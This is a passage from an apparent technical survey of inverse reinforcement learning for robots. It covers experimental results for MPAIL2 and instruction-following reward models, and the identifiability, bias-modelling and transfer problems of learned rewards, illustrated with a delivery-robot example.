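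The planner helps because it can respond to a new reward immediately, while the policy has to be retrained. After 100 rounds of simulated block pushing, the robot succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the planner and 22 per cent with the policy alone. By 500 rounds the reward had settled, and the robot did better with the policy alone, succeeding 63 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent with the planner.

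### What 82 per cent means

In the pick-and-place task, a robot arm had to grasp a block measuring 4 by 4 by 3 cm, lift it and put it down beyond a line at least 18 cm away. An operator demonstrated this ten times using a keyboard. MPAIL2 reached 82 per cent success in under 40 minutes, including resets and learning. Behavioural cloning from the same ten demonstrations reached 12 per cent, and reinforcement learning with rewards supplied by the operator reached 0 per cent after the same amount of practice. Both of these methods also had the operator's commands, which MPAIL2 did not.

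Han and colleagues ran two other tasks, and the results vary a good deal.

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, last version | Behavioural cloning | Reinforcement learning with supplied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block past a line | 100% | 62% | 94% | 0% |
| Pick-and-place | 82% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% | 0% |

The "best version" is the most successful of the copies saved during training, which the researchers identified by testing them afterwards. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the result, and someone using the robot outside a laboratory might not have such tests to guide the choice. The last version of MPAIL2 does clearly worse than cloning on block pushing and about the same on the mug. Each figure averages only three training runs, though the whole study took more than 96, which is a large effort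 for real-robot learning.

MPAIL2 may have done better on pick-and-place because it learned to try again after missing the block. The cloned policy often went through the rest of the movement with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did this too at first, but after about ten minutes it began going back for the block, although nobody had demonstrated a second attempt. Carrying nothing across the table resembles the demonstrations less than carrying a block does, so it earns less reward. An inferred reward is supposed to help a robot learn this kind of recovery, which copying does not. But ten demonstrations are very few for cloning, and an operator who spends 40 minutes putting a block back in place could have used some of that time to record more.

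The zero scores for reinforcement learning also need careful interpretation. In pick-and-place, the arm never touched the block, so it rarely earned a reward to learn from. The group also ran reinforcement learning without the pre-trained vision network that earlier real-robot work nearly always used with it. They say their comparison is about how efficiently each method learns from little practice, not what it could eventually achieve.

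It is also unclear how much of the success came from the inferred reward. Without the planner, MPAIL2's best version had a 16 per cent success rate on pick-and-place. Without the world model as well, the rate was 0, the same as for reinforcement learning with supplied rewards, although the system did learn to reach for the object. The fairest test of the inferred reward would be to run the full system with a hand-written reward instead, but the published comparisons do not include this test.

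The learned reward was difficult to check directly. On real block-pushing runs not used in training, it was higher when the block ended up nearer the goal. But untrained reward networks with random weights showed correlations of similar strength, some in the wrong direction, because almost anything computed from the camera image changes with the block's position. Training reliably got the direction right, but Han and colleagues warn that the strength of the correlation is not evidence that the reward tracks progress.

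### What carried over to a new task

The group also tested whether a robot that had learned one task could learn a related one faster. They took a system trained to push a block one way and trained it further to push it the opposite way. It reached 90 per cent after 20 minutes, while one trained from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88. On pick-and-place in the opposite direction, the best versions reached 94 per cent with the earlier training and 53 without it. The last versions reached 47 and 43 per cent, with wide variation between runs, so the benefit there is much less certain.

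When the researchers transferred only the encoder and the dynamics network, and trained the reward, value and policy from scratch, the robot did about as well as when they transferred everything. Apparently, the robot benefited mainly from its knowledge of how arms and objects move. This makes sense, since a reward for moving a block to the left is of little use when the block has to go right. These experiments, like the almond pouring, therefore do not show that an inferred reward helps in a new situation. Other researchers have designed rewards specifically to keep working when the situation changes.

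The robot also learned to push a block from one fixed camera's images, without joint readings. It reached 63 per cent, against 26 for a cloned policy that also had the operator's commands. This brings the method closer to learning by watching, but the videos showed the same robot doing the task under operator control. MPAIL2 has not yet learned from a video of a person, whose hand looks and moves differently from a gripper. An operator also had to choose the demonstrations and reset the objects, and safety came from limits on where the arm could move, not from anything it had learned.

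### Reward models that follow instructions

In 2025 and 2026, other groups built general-purpose reward models to avoid learning a separate reward for each task. These models use video to score how well a robot is carrying out a written instruction. Most rely on vision-language models, which are networks trained on large collections of images and text.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video of the whole attempt. They had many recordings of robots succeeding but few of robots failing, so they created failed examples from the successful ones. For example, changing the instruction to "put the cup in the sink" turns a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf into a failure. Keeping the original instruction but cutting the video off before the cup reaches the shelf turns it into an example of partial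 progress. The training set contained about 45,000 scored attempts.

IRL infers the goal from behaviour, whereas a general-purpose reward model takes it from a typed instruction. The model learns from scored examples to recognise whether a video shows the robot meeting that goal.

Recognising success is still hard for these models. Lee and colleagues tested 22 of them on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with scores that people had checked, and none did well across all the tasks. The researchers' two models came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. In simulation, robots trained with more accurate reward models also performed better, with a correlation of 0.83. The larger of the researchers' models then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning on a real robot, which did better than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, but worse than with rewards from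 a person.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, come closer to IRL because they learn the reward from a small set of demonstrations, each paired with language. For a new variation of a task, the robot needs only an instruction and some further practice. They report that this made a pre-trained policy for a real two-armed robot five times better, though a low starting point can make such a ratio large. *TOPReward* (2026) requires no training on robot tasks. It estimates progress from the probabilities that an existing vision-language model assigns to its possible outputs, and it tracked progress effectively on a new set of 130 real tasks. Tracking progress in a recording is easier than training a robot, because a robot in training may find behaviour that scores well without completing the task.

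Written instructions also leave out requirements. "Put the plate in the rack" does not specify gentleness, and the PR2 cracked its plate using a cost function meant to specify that same task. The people who guided the arm put the plate in gently without having to write a formula for gentleness, and the robot did not break the plate when it used the cost inferred from their movements. A model that scores only progress towards the instruction might give the highest score for ramming the plate into the right slot, as long as the plate stayed intact. Demonstrations can still supply such unstated requirements if the learning method captures them.

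## Why can the same behaviour be explained by many rewards?

Many reward functions could have led the PR2 robot to put a plate in a rack, whatever the people guiding its arm had in mind, so even a perfect record of behaviour may not be enough to determine what the demonstrator wanted.

Suppose the delivery robot's driver never makes a mistake, and always takes the route with 12 m of pavement instead of the one with 4 m of pavement and 4 m of grass. Pavement costs 1 per metre and grass costs w, so the routes cost 12 and 4 + 4w. His choice shows only that w is at least 2. A robot with a grass cost of 2.5 and a robot with a grass cost of 100 will both follow him at this fork, and recording more trips through it will not show which cost is right. In a garden where crossing 1 m of grass saves a 30 m detour, the robot with the lower cost will cross and the other will go round. The driver would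 probably want the robot to cross if he only wanted to keep the wheels clean, but he might not if he was protecting newly sown grass.

Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. The true reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would be enough to single it out. Some differences between rewards never affect what a robot does, and others affect it only when conditions change.

### Differences that cancel out

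Doubling every reward is harmless, because it leaves the order of the options unchanged. A less obvious example is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is the discount factor. Over a run that starts in state s₀, the additions come to

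γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The last term shrinks towards zero with the powers of γ, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total discounted reward of every run from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, so the best run is still the best.

The delivery robot's two routes share the first 4 m of pavement, up to a corner. Suppose the penalty for crossing grass is 2.5 per metre, there is no discounting, and the potential is 10 at the corner and 0 at the gate and the door.

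| Part of the trip | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to corner, 4 m of pavement | −4 | 6 |
| Corner to door, 8 m of pavement | −8 | −18 |
| Corner to door, 4 m of grass | −10 | −20 |
| Whole trip on pavement | −12 | −12 |
| Whole trip with the grass | −14 | −14 |

A robot would take the same route under both sets of rewards, even though someone reading the shaped rewards might think the driver enjoys visiting the corner. Even if the driver occasionally made mistakes, they would not help tell the two sets apart, because the maximum entropy formula depends only on how the totals compare.

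### How much a perfect record leaves open

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly how much the reward can vary without changing the behaviour. They considered a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to λ times the entropy of the choices, and who therefore takes every action some of the time. They assumed that the observer knows the exact probability of each action, the dynamics, the discount factor and λ, which is far more than a roboticist could learn from a few drives.

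Even then, one can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward will fit both those values and the behaviour:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The value v(s) is the total the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards. The behaviour determines the first term on the right but doesn't restrict v.

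Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. Suppose a town has 100 junctions with three turns at each, so there are 300 unknown rewards. The three probabilities at a junction add up to 1, so knowing two gives the third. The behaviour therefore provides only 200 independent constraints on the 300 rewards, which leaves 100 values free to choose, one for each junction.

Cao and co-authors argue that many rewards can explain the same behaviour because immediate rewards are hard to separate from future ones. A woman who walks up a hill every evening may enjoy the climb or put up with it for the view, and her walks look the same either way.

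### When the hidden difference matters

Rewards that produce the same behaviour under one set of dynamics can produce different behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose the engineer stores one reward for each action in each place. The shaped rewards then give the robot 6 for leaving the gate by the main path. This number includes the potential of the corner, because the path led there when the driver recorded his trips.

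Builders then divert the main path so that it loops back to the gate, which leaves a 20 m side path as the only way to the door. Under the original rewards, the robot gets −4 for each lap of the loop, so it takes the side path. Under the shaped rewards, it gets +6 per lap, so it keeps circling and never makes the delivery. This happens because the shaped rewards store the old dynamics, including the change in potential for where the main path used to lead. Potential shaping would still be harmless if the computer calculated that change from where the robot actually ended up, because a lap that starts and ends at the gate leaves the potential unchanged.

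*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses a different ambiguity, which arises when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose a robot crossing an icy patch slips one time in ten, and going round carries a penalty of 4. If the penalty is 1 for a safe crossing and 11 for a slip, the average penalty for crossing is 2. The average is also 2 if every crossing carries a penalty of 2, whether or not the robot slips. The driver crosses in both cases, so his behaviour cannot show which reward is correct. If the robot slips half the time in colder weather, the average penalty for crossing rises to 6 under the first reward, and the robot should go round. Under the second reward, the penalty is still 2 and the robot should cross.

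Skalse and his co-authors proved a general version of this. If the outcomes of some actions have different probabilities in a new environment, then for any average rewards we choose for those actions, some reward function will fit the original behaviour perfectly and give those averages in the new environment. The behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee that a learned reward will work after the dynamics change.

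Skalse and colleagues also compared what different kinds of data reveal. A perfect demonstrator shows only which actions are best, while one whose lapses follow the exponential rule also shows how much better they are. Even the second kind doesn't reveal potential shaping or trade-offs between possible outcomes, as with the ice. Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour could reveal still more. But they warn that these conclusions depend heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

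### Why most robots can ignore this

A robot that repeats a task in similar conditions needs only a reward that leads to the right behaviour in those conditions. At the original fork, any grass penalty above 2 works. Skalse and colleagues found that, for most kinds of data they studied, the remaining ambiguity does not matter if the robot will act in the same environment and only needs an optimal policy.

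The engineers' choice of features also removes much of the ambiguity. Crusher's cost function used only general features of the ground, so it could not give a bonus to one particular corner. In Google Maps, where every stretch of road can have its own weight, potential shaping is possible but harmless, because it changes the total for every route between a given start and destination by the same amount.

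Engineers can also watch the robot and correct a reward that leads to bad behaviour. They don't need to know whether the reward matches the demonstrator's motives. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes this use of IRL, to imitate behaviour, from its use to find out what a person prefers.

### Watching the demonstrator in other environments

Observing the same person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the driver also crosses 5 m of grass to avoid 20 m of pavement, the penalty for grass can be at most 4 per metre. Together with the choice at the original fork, this puts the penalty between 2 and 4. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh developed this idea in 2016. According to a summary by Cao and his co-authors, Amin and Singh showed that suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, except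 for its scale and an added constant.

Two environments are typically enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the demonstrator varies his actions in the way Cao et al. assume. The environments must differ sufficiently in their dynamics or in how much the demonstrator discounts the future. If a landslide diverts the path so that it no longer reaches the view, and the woman still climbs the hill every evening, she probably enjoys the climb. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to two experts who share a reward but act in different environments.

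This remedy requires that the reward stay the same across the environments, and that the observer know how each demonstrator discounts the future and how often he makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues also note that when the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the behaviour can produce large errors in the reward. It is also much harder to vary the circumstances of people's lives to find out what they want than to lay out another garden.

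### Three explanations of one driver

So far, the observer has known how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Nobody knows this exactly for people, who forget things, follow habits and make predictable mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred without this knowledge. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and habits.

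At least three explanations fit the driver who always takes the pavement.

| Explanation | What the driver wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To avoid grass | He takes the route that best serves his aim |
| Anti-rational | To cross as much grass as possible | He takes the route that worst serves his aim |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | He takes the pavement whatever the rewards are |

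The anti-rational explanation reverses both the reward and the way of choosing, and the two changes cancel out. It therefore makes the same predictions as the rational explanation in every garden, so more varied demonstrations can't distinguish them. The indifferent explanation can also cover every garden if it includes everything the driver would do there.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if there are no restrictions on the planner. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

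A machine that tried to help the driver without further assumptions could do badly. Its regret is how much reward it loses compared with the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward that fits the behaviour. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. If it simply picks one, it may lose 2. Tossing a coin reduces the average loss to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower average.

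### Why simplicity does not settle it

It is implausible that the driver loves grass and always fails to reach it, so the natural response is to have the computer prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

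1. A reward and a planner together determine the behaviour. Any program that describes them can therefore produce the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. The indifferent explanation consists of that shortest description and an instruction to ignore the reward. It is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
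3. Another explanation gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, and has him always take the action with the highest immediate reward. This is also about as simple as possible.
4. Whatever the right explanation is, reversing both its reward and its planner takes only a few more instructions. The opposite reward is therefore about as simple as the right one.

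These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single symbol, but they would already need to know that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these rivals, because it must contain information that is not in the behaviour, including which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of every such bias.

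Human behaviour comes from a mind with goals and limited abilities, so the shortest description of the behaviour might include those goals. The indifferent explanation could still use the same description and add a short instruction to ignore the reward, so the right explanation might be only slightly shorter. Even a small difference can matter, because under a standard simplicity rule each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, and 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less likely. But when the difference is this small, the choice of programming language, which has nothing to do with the driver, could determine which explanation is shorter.

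People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot provide them. Under their result, learning what people want is still possible, but someone has to supply such assumptions. The standard IRL methods already have some built in. Maximum entropy IRL, for example, assumes that people usually choose well and that their lapses are random.

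### Mistakes that do not average out

Random lapses are relatively easy to handle, because more data gives a better estimate of how often they happen. A systematic mistake does not average out. Suppose the driver believes that the short cut crosses 6 m of grass when it really crosses 4, and takes the pavement nine times in ten. Allowing for his belief, the maximum entropy calculation is

(4 + 6w) − 12 = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which gives w ≈ 1.70

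An observer who assumed the driver knew the true length would get 2.55, as before, and recording a thousand more trips would only make this wrong answer more precise. Given a choice between 5 m of grass and 10 m of pavement in a garden, the robot would then take the pavement, although the driver would have preferred the grass.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways in which wrong assumptions about a person can mislead IRL. An algorithm that is wrong about what she can do may infer that she dislikes an action that was never open to her. It may also be wrong about what she knows. If she walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew its opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, an algorithm that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting her passwords likes doing so.

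In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice procrastinates until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans set the unpleasantness of the work at 1 and used IRL to infer how much she values completing the task. Under the standard assumption of rational choice with random lapses, the estimate after six days of waiting was that she almost certainly valued completion at less than 1. When she did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the method now treated her whole record as very noisy.

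They then allowed for the possibility that Alice might discount hyperbolically, so that even a short delay greatly reduces how much a reward or cost counts. For illustration, suppose a delay of d days divides the value of a reward or cost by 1 + d. Completing the task is worth 3.6 to Alice, and the benefit arrives two days after she does the work.

value of working today = 3.6/3 − 1 = 0.2

value of working tomorrow, as judged today = 3.6/4 − 1/2 = 0.4

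Each morning she would rather work tomorrow. On the last day, she can no longer put it off, and 0.2 is better than nothing, so she works. She cares about the task throughout. With this possibility included, the inferred probability that she didn't care about it never came close to 1.

A model can make such errors and still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but small mistakes might lower its score below 99 per cent. If a short cut to the goal then opened up, the model with the better score would wrongly predict that she would ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that the details of how she works might favour the right explanation, but they point out that simple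 models of language have often predicted the next word better than models that included sentence structure.

A model can predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. One example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. A reward for smoking would predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations. Most people would still hesitate to conclude that he values smoking, because they know something about addiction. Some researchers have proposed giving more weight to choices made after careful reflection. That may help, but someone has to decide what counts as careful reflection.

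Steinhardt and Evans also doubt that ordinary records of human life are as useful as their quantity suggests. A car can record the driver's exact steering and braking, but a video of two pilots does not list their actions. If one of the pilots hits an attacker by reflex, the algorithm needs a rule for deciding whether this reflects his values. Online records may include a student's reading but not the exam she was preparing for. Snapshots of many people make it hard to tell whether they have different plans or are at different stages of the same plan.

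### How wrong can the model of people be?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. Skalse and Abate analysed mathematically when an observer with unlimited data but the wrong model of how people choose would still infer a good enough reward. One standard they used requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and a stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

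If the observer assumes that people choose perfectly, it cannot treat any of their behaviour as a mistake, so it infers a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. If that behaviour was not optimal under the true reward, the inferred and true rewards have different optimal policies.

Assuming that lapses follow the exponential rule works better. Whatever the pattern of mistakes, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the best action in every situation is also the most likely one. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she usually waits when she ought to work. To meet the stricter standard, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy people are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for maximum causal entropy, the version of maximum entropy IRL for actions with uncertain outcomes.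 Skalse and Abate also found that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

These standards are strict because the inferred reward has to be right for every possible true reward. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors instead. They still concluded that a very slight mistake in the model of human behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

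Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They first proved a similar negative result. For tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to brake, they constructed a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but for whom IRL infers a badly wrong reward. They changed the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, a mismatch that is unlikely to arise by chance.

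They then found a condition under which errors stay in proportion:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the model and the person

The difference on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. The number c is larger when behaviour responds more strongly to the reward. If the average difference is 0.01 and c is 2, the squared error is at most 0.01. If the average difference is the same but c is 0.01, the limit is 2, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

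Hong and her co-authors ran simulations of more natural mistakes. In three small grid worlds, an agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1. It had to avoid lava, and 30 per cent of the time it moved in a different direction from the one it chose. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, some misjudged the engine's power and others had not finished learning to fly. In all the tests, small differences between the model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

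Ten people then played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled flights and treated it as the true human behaviour. They tested models that mixed this policy with near-perfect flying in different proportions. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model became more like the human policy, without any sudden large errors.

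This is encouraging for tasks where engineers have already narrowed down the possible rewards. In each experiment only one number was unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and the mathematics relied on the assumption that the data could identify it. The human policy was also one of the models in the mixture, so the most accurate model was guaranteed to be correct. Skalse and Abate considered a much wider range of possible rewards, and their pessimism is more relevant to the proposal to infer everything a person values, because nobody can reduce that to one unknown number in advance.

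### Learning the biases, or stating them

An algorithm could try to learn both people's rewards and their biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted this in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge about the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two kinds of knowledge that can make it possible. The algorithm can assume that people are close to noisily rational, which rules out the driver who always does the opposite of what he wants. Or it can first learn from tasks where the reward is known. If we tell players where to land a spacecraft and watch them crash, we can learn how they go wrong and use this to infer their aims in other tasks. This assumes that they make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

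The alternative is to write the assumptions down. Steinhardt and Evans did this when they allowed for hyperbolic discounting, as did the Crusher team when they discarded moments in which a driver headed into an unseen dead end. According to Hong and colleagues, Lawrence Chan and others found in 2021 that a demonstrator with a known bias can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people check them and disagree.

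People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An engineer who models Alice as a procrastinator has similarly decided to give more weight to her plan to work tomorrow than to her choice to relax today. Her behaviour also fits someone who values her free days and works only because of the deadline.

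## Does a learned reward hold in situations nobody demonstrated?

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions is to use it in new situations, as with the delivery robot's grass cost. LittleDog's learned costs passed a modest test of this kind on harder terrain, but MPAIL2's head start on a reversed task came mainly from its model of how objects move. In a direct test, researchers keep the learned reward fixed, change the robot or its surroundings, and have the robot work out new behaviour from that reward.

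### A different maze and a damaged body

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a form of adversarial IRL for such changes. They wanted to avoid potential shaping, which can send a robot round in circles when a path moves. Their discriminator therefore learns a score with two parts:

score of a step = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

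Here s is the current state and s′ is the next state. The network h can represent any shaping, which leaves the reward in g. Because g receives only the state, it cannot store where an action led in the training environment. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, apart from an added constant, if training succeeds completely, the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

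The researchers tested this in a small simulated maze. The demonstrations went round a wall on the left, and the researchers then changed the wall so that the only way past was on the right. A policy trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while policies trained on rewards that also depended on the action went back to the blocked route.

They also recorded a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. When trained on the learned reward, the ant found a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. Its average score over five runs was 130.3, well below the 315.5 from training on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards.

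Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance when nothing changes. A simulated running "half-cheetah" with its original body scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions.

Other researchers had mixed results with these tests. *f-IRL* (2020) reported that adversarial IRL fell short of the published ant score, although the paper's own method got the disabled ant to crawl. *OPIRL* (2021) found that earlier IRL methods did not reach near-optimal performance when the environment's structure changed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported better transfer with a modified training procedure, in tests that included an ant with legs twice as long. How well a reward transfers seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

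### Moving the blocks

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, set harder goals than running forwards. A simulated robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a two-dimensional workspace. One task is to line up all the blocks, and another is to push every block of a certain colour into a region of that colour. For each of eight tasks, the robot learned from ten human demonstrations, all with the same starting layout. The researchers chose layouts from which a person could work out the goal, then changed one aspect at a time. A perfect demonstrator scores 1 and a robot that does nothing scores 0.

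| Method | Original layout | New positions | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

On one task, the robot drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. When a block had an unfamiliar colour, the robot sometimes froze or went the wrong way, even on tasks where colour didn't matter. Toyer and colleagues point out that 14-month-old infants can copy what someone does with an object even when its colour and shape change.

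These results are only indirect evidence about IRL, because generative adversarial imitation produces no lasting reward and the researchers tested the finished policies in the new layouts without retraining them. They also tried Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method but could not get it to work well on most tasks. Still, the scores show that training robots to be indistinguishable from a demonstrator in one layout can teach them little about the goal.

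### Five demonstrations and an unfamiliar box

One way to make a reward ignore colours and camera angles is to keep them out of its inputs. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, do this with FLORA, a system that learns from five demonstrations. A person or an object detector first marks the parts of the scene that matter, such as the gripper and the lid of a box. Software tracks points on these parts in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the objects. A large language model then writes short programs that estimate progress from those positions, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in each program. The language model revises the programs based on how well they fit the demonstrations, including some held back from the tuning.

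The robot's reward is a success signal plus the change in estimated progress and a bonus for milestones. The progress and milestone terms are a form of potential shaping, so they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. This protects the robot from a bad progress estimate, but it also means that the success signal, rather than the demonstrations, defines the goal. On the real robot, that signal came from a classifier.

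Xu and colleagues taught a robot arm to open a box, then changed the scene in five ways. For each change, they kept the learned reward and trained a new policy for 30 minutes. They compared FLORA with a version of the language-guided reward model ReWiND and with the success signal alone.

| Change | FLORA | ReWiND | Success signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 20/20 | 10/20 | 0/20 |
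| Position shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 19/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 15/20 | 2/20 | 0/20 |
| First new box | 18/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Second new box | 17/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

These are strong results for a real arm after so little training. The new boxes differed in colour, texture and size but had the same kind of hinge, and the arm, the task and the meaning of success did not change. The learned reward therefore worked despite changes in appearance and position, but the experiment did not test it with a different mechanism or a different standard of success.

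The demonstrations also had to be varied. In a simulated lever-pulling task, the researchers compared FLORA's ranking of good and bad attempts with the simulator's. For attempts in shifted positions, the correlation was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions, but only 0.17 when they covered an eighth of it. With the narrower demonstrations, the correlation in familiar positions was still 0.89, so testing only there would not have revealed the problem. FLORA also assumes that a task never requires undoing progress, so a robot loses reward while pulling out a jammed peg, even if it needs to do so to try again.

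### A flower bed that counts as grass

A learned reward can fail in a new place because the robot does not measure something the demonstrator cares about. Suppose the robot's map records both lawn and flower beds as "grass", but the driver's true cost is 1.5 per metre for lawn and 20 for flowers. He works in two gardens, each with the usual choice between 12 m of pavement and a short cut over 4 m of pavement and 4 m of grass. In one garden the short cut crosses lawn and has a cost of 10, so under the maximum entropy model he takes it 88% of the time. In the other it crosses flowers and has a cost of 84, so he almost never takes it.

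If the robot learns from equal numbers of trips in the two gardens, the short cut appears in 44 per cent of its data. The calculation is then

4w − 8 = ln(56/44) ≈ 0.24, which gives w ≈ 2.06

This grass cost of 2.06 per metre is too high for lawn and far too low for flowers. In a new garden with 20 m of pavement or 5 m of flower bed, the robot calculates a cost of 10.3 for the flowers and drives through them, although the driver would put it at 100. A million more trips would not correct the estimate, because the lawn route and the flower route have identical features and every reward function built from those features gives them the same total. A neural network would have the same problem unless its input distinguished flowers from lawn.

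The data do show a problem with the model. With w at 2.06, it predicts that the driver takes the short cut 44 times in 100 in either garden, as though he had almost no preference. His real choices are highly regular, and they look erratic only because the model lacks the feature that explains them.

### Noticing that no known feature fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this warning into a method. They use the exponential model with an extra number β:

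P(demonstration) is proportional to exp(−β × cost)

The person acts at random when β is 0 and almost perfectly when it is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. If the inferred β is low for every choice of weights, either the person is very erratic or she cares about something the robot cannot represent.

In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features included the distances to the table and the laptop, but not the distance to the person. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot identified the right feature with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights.

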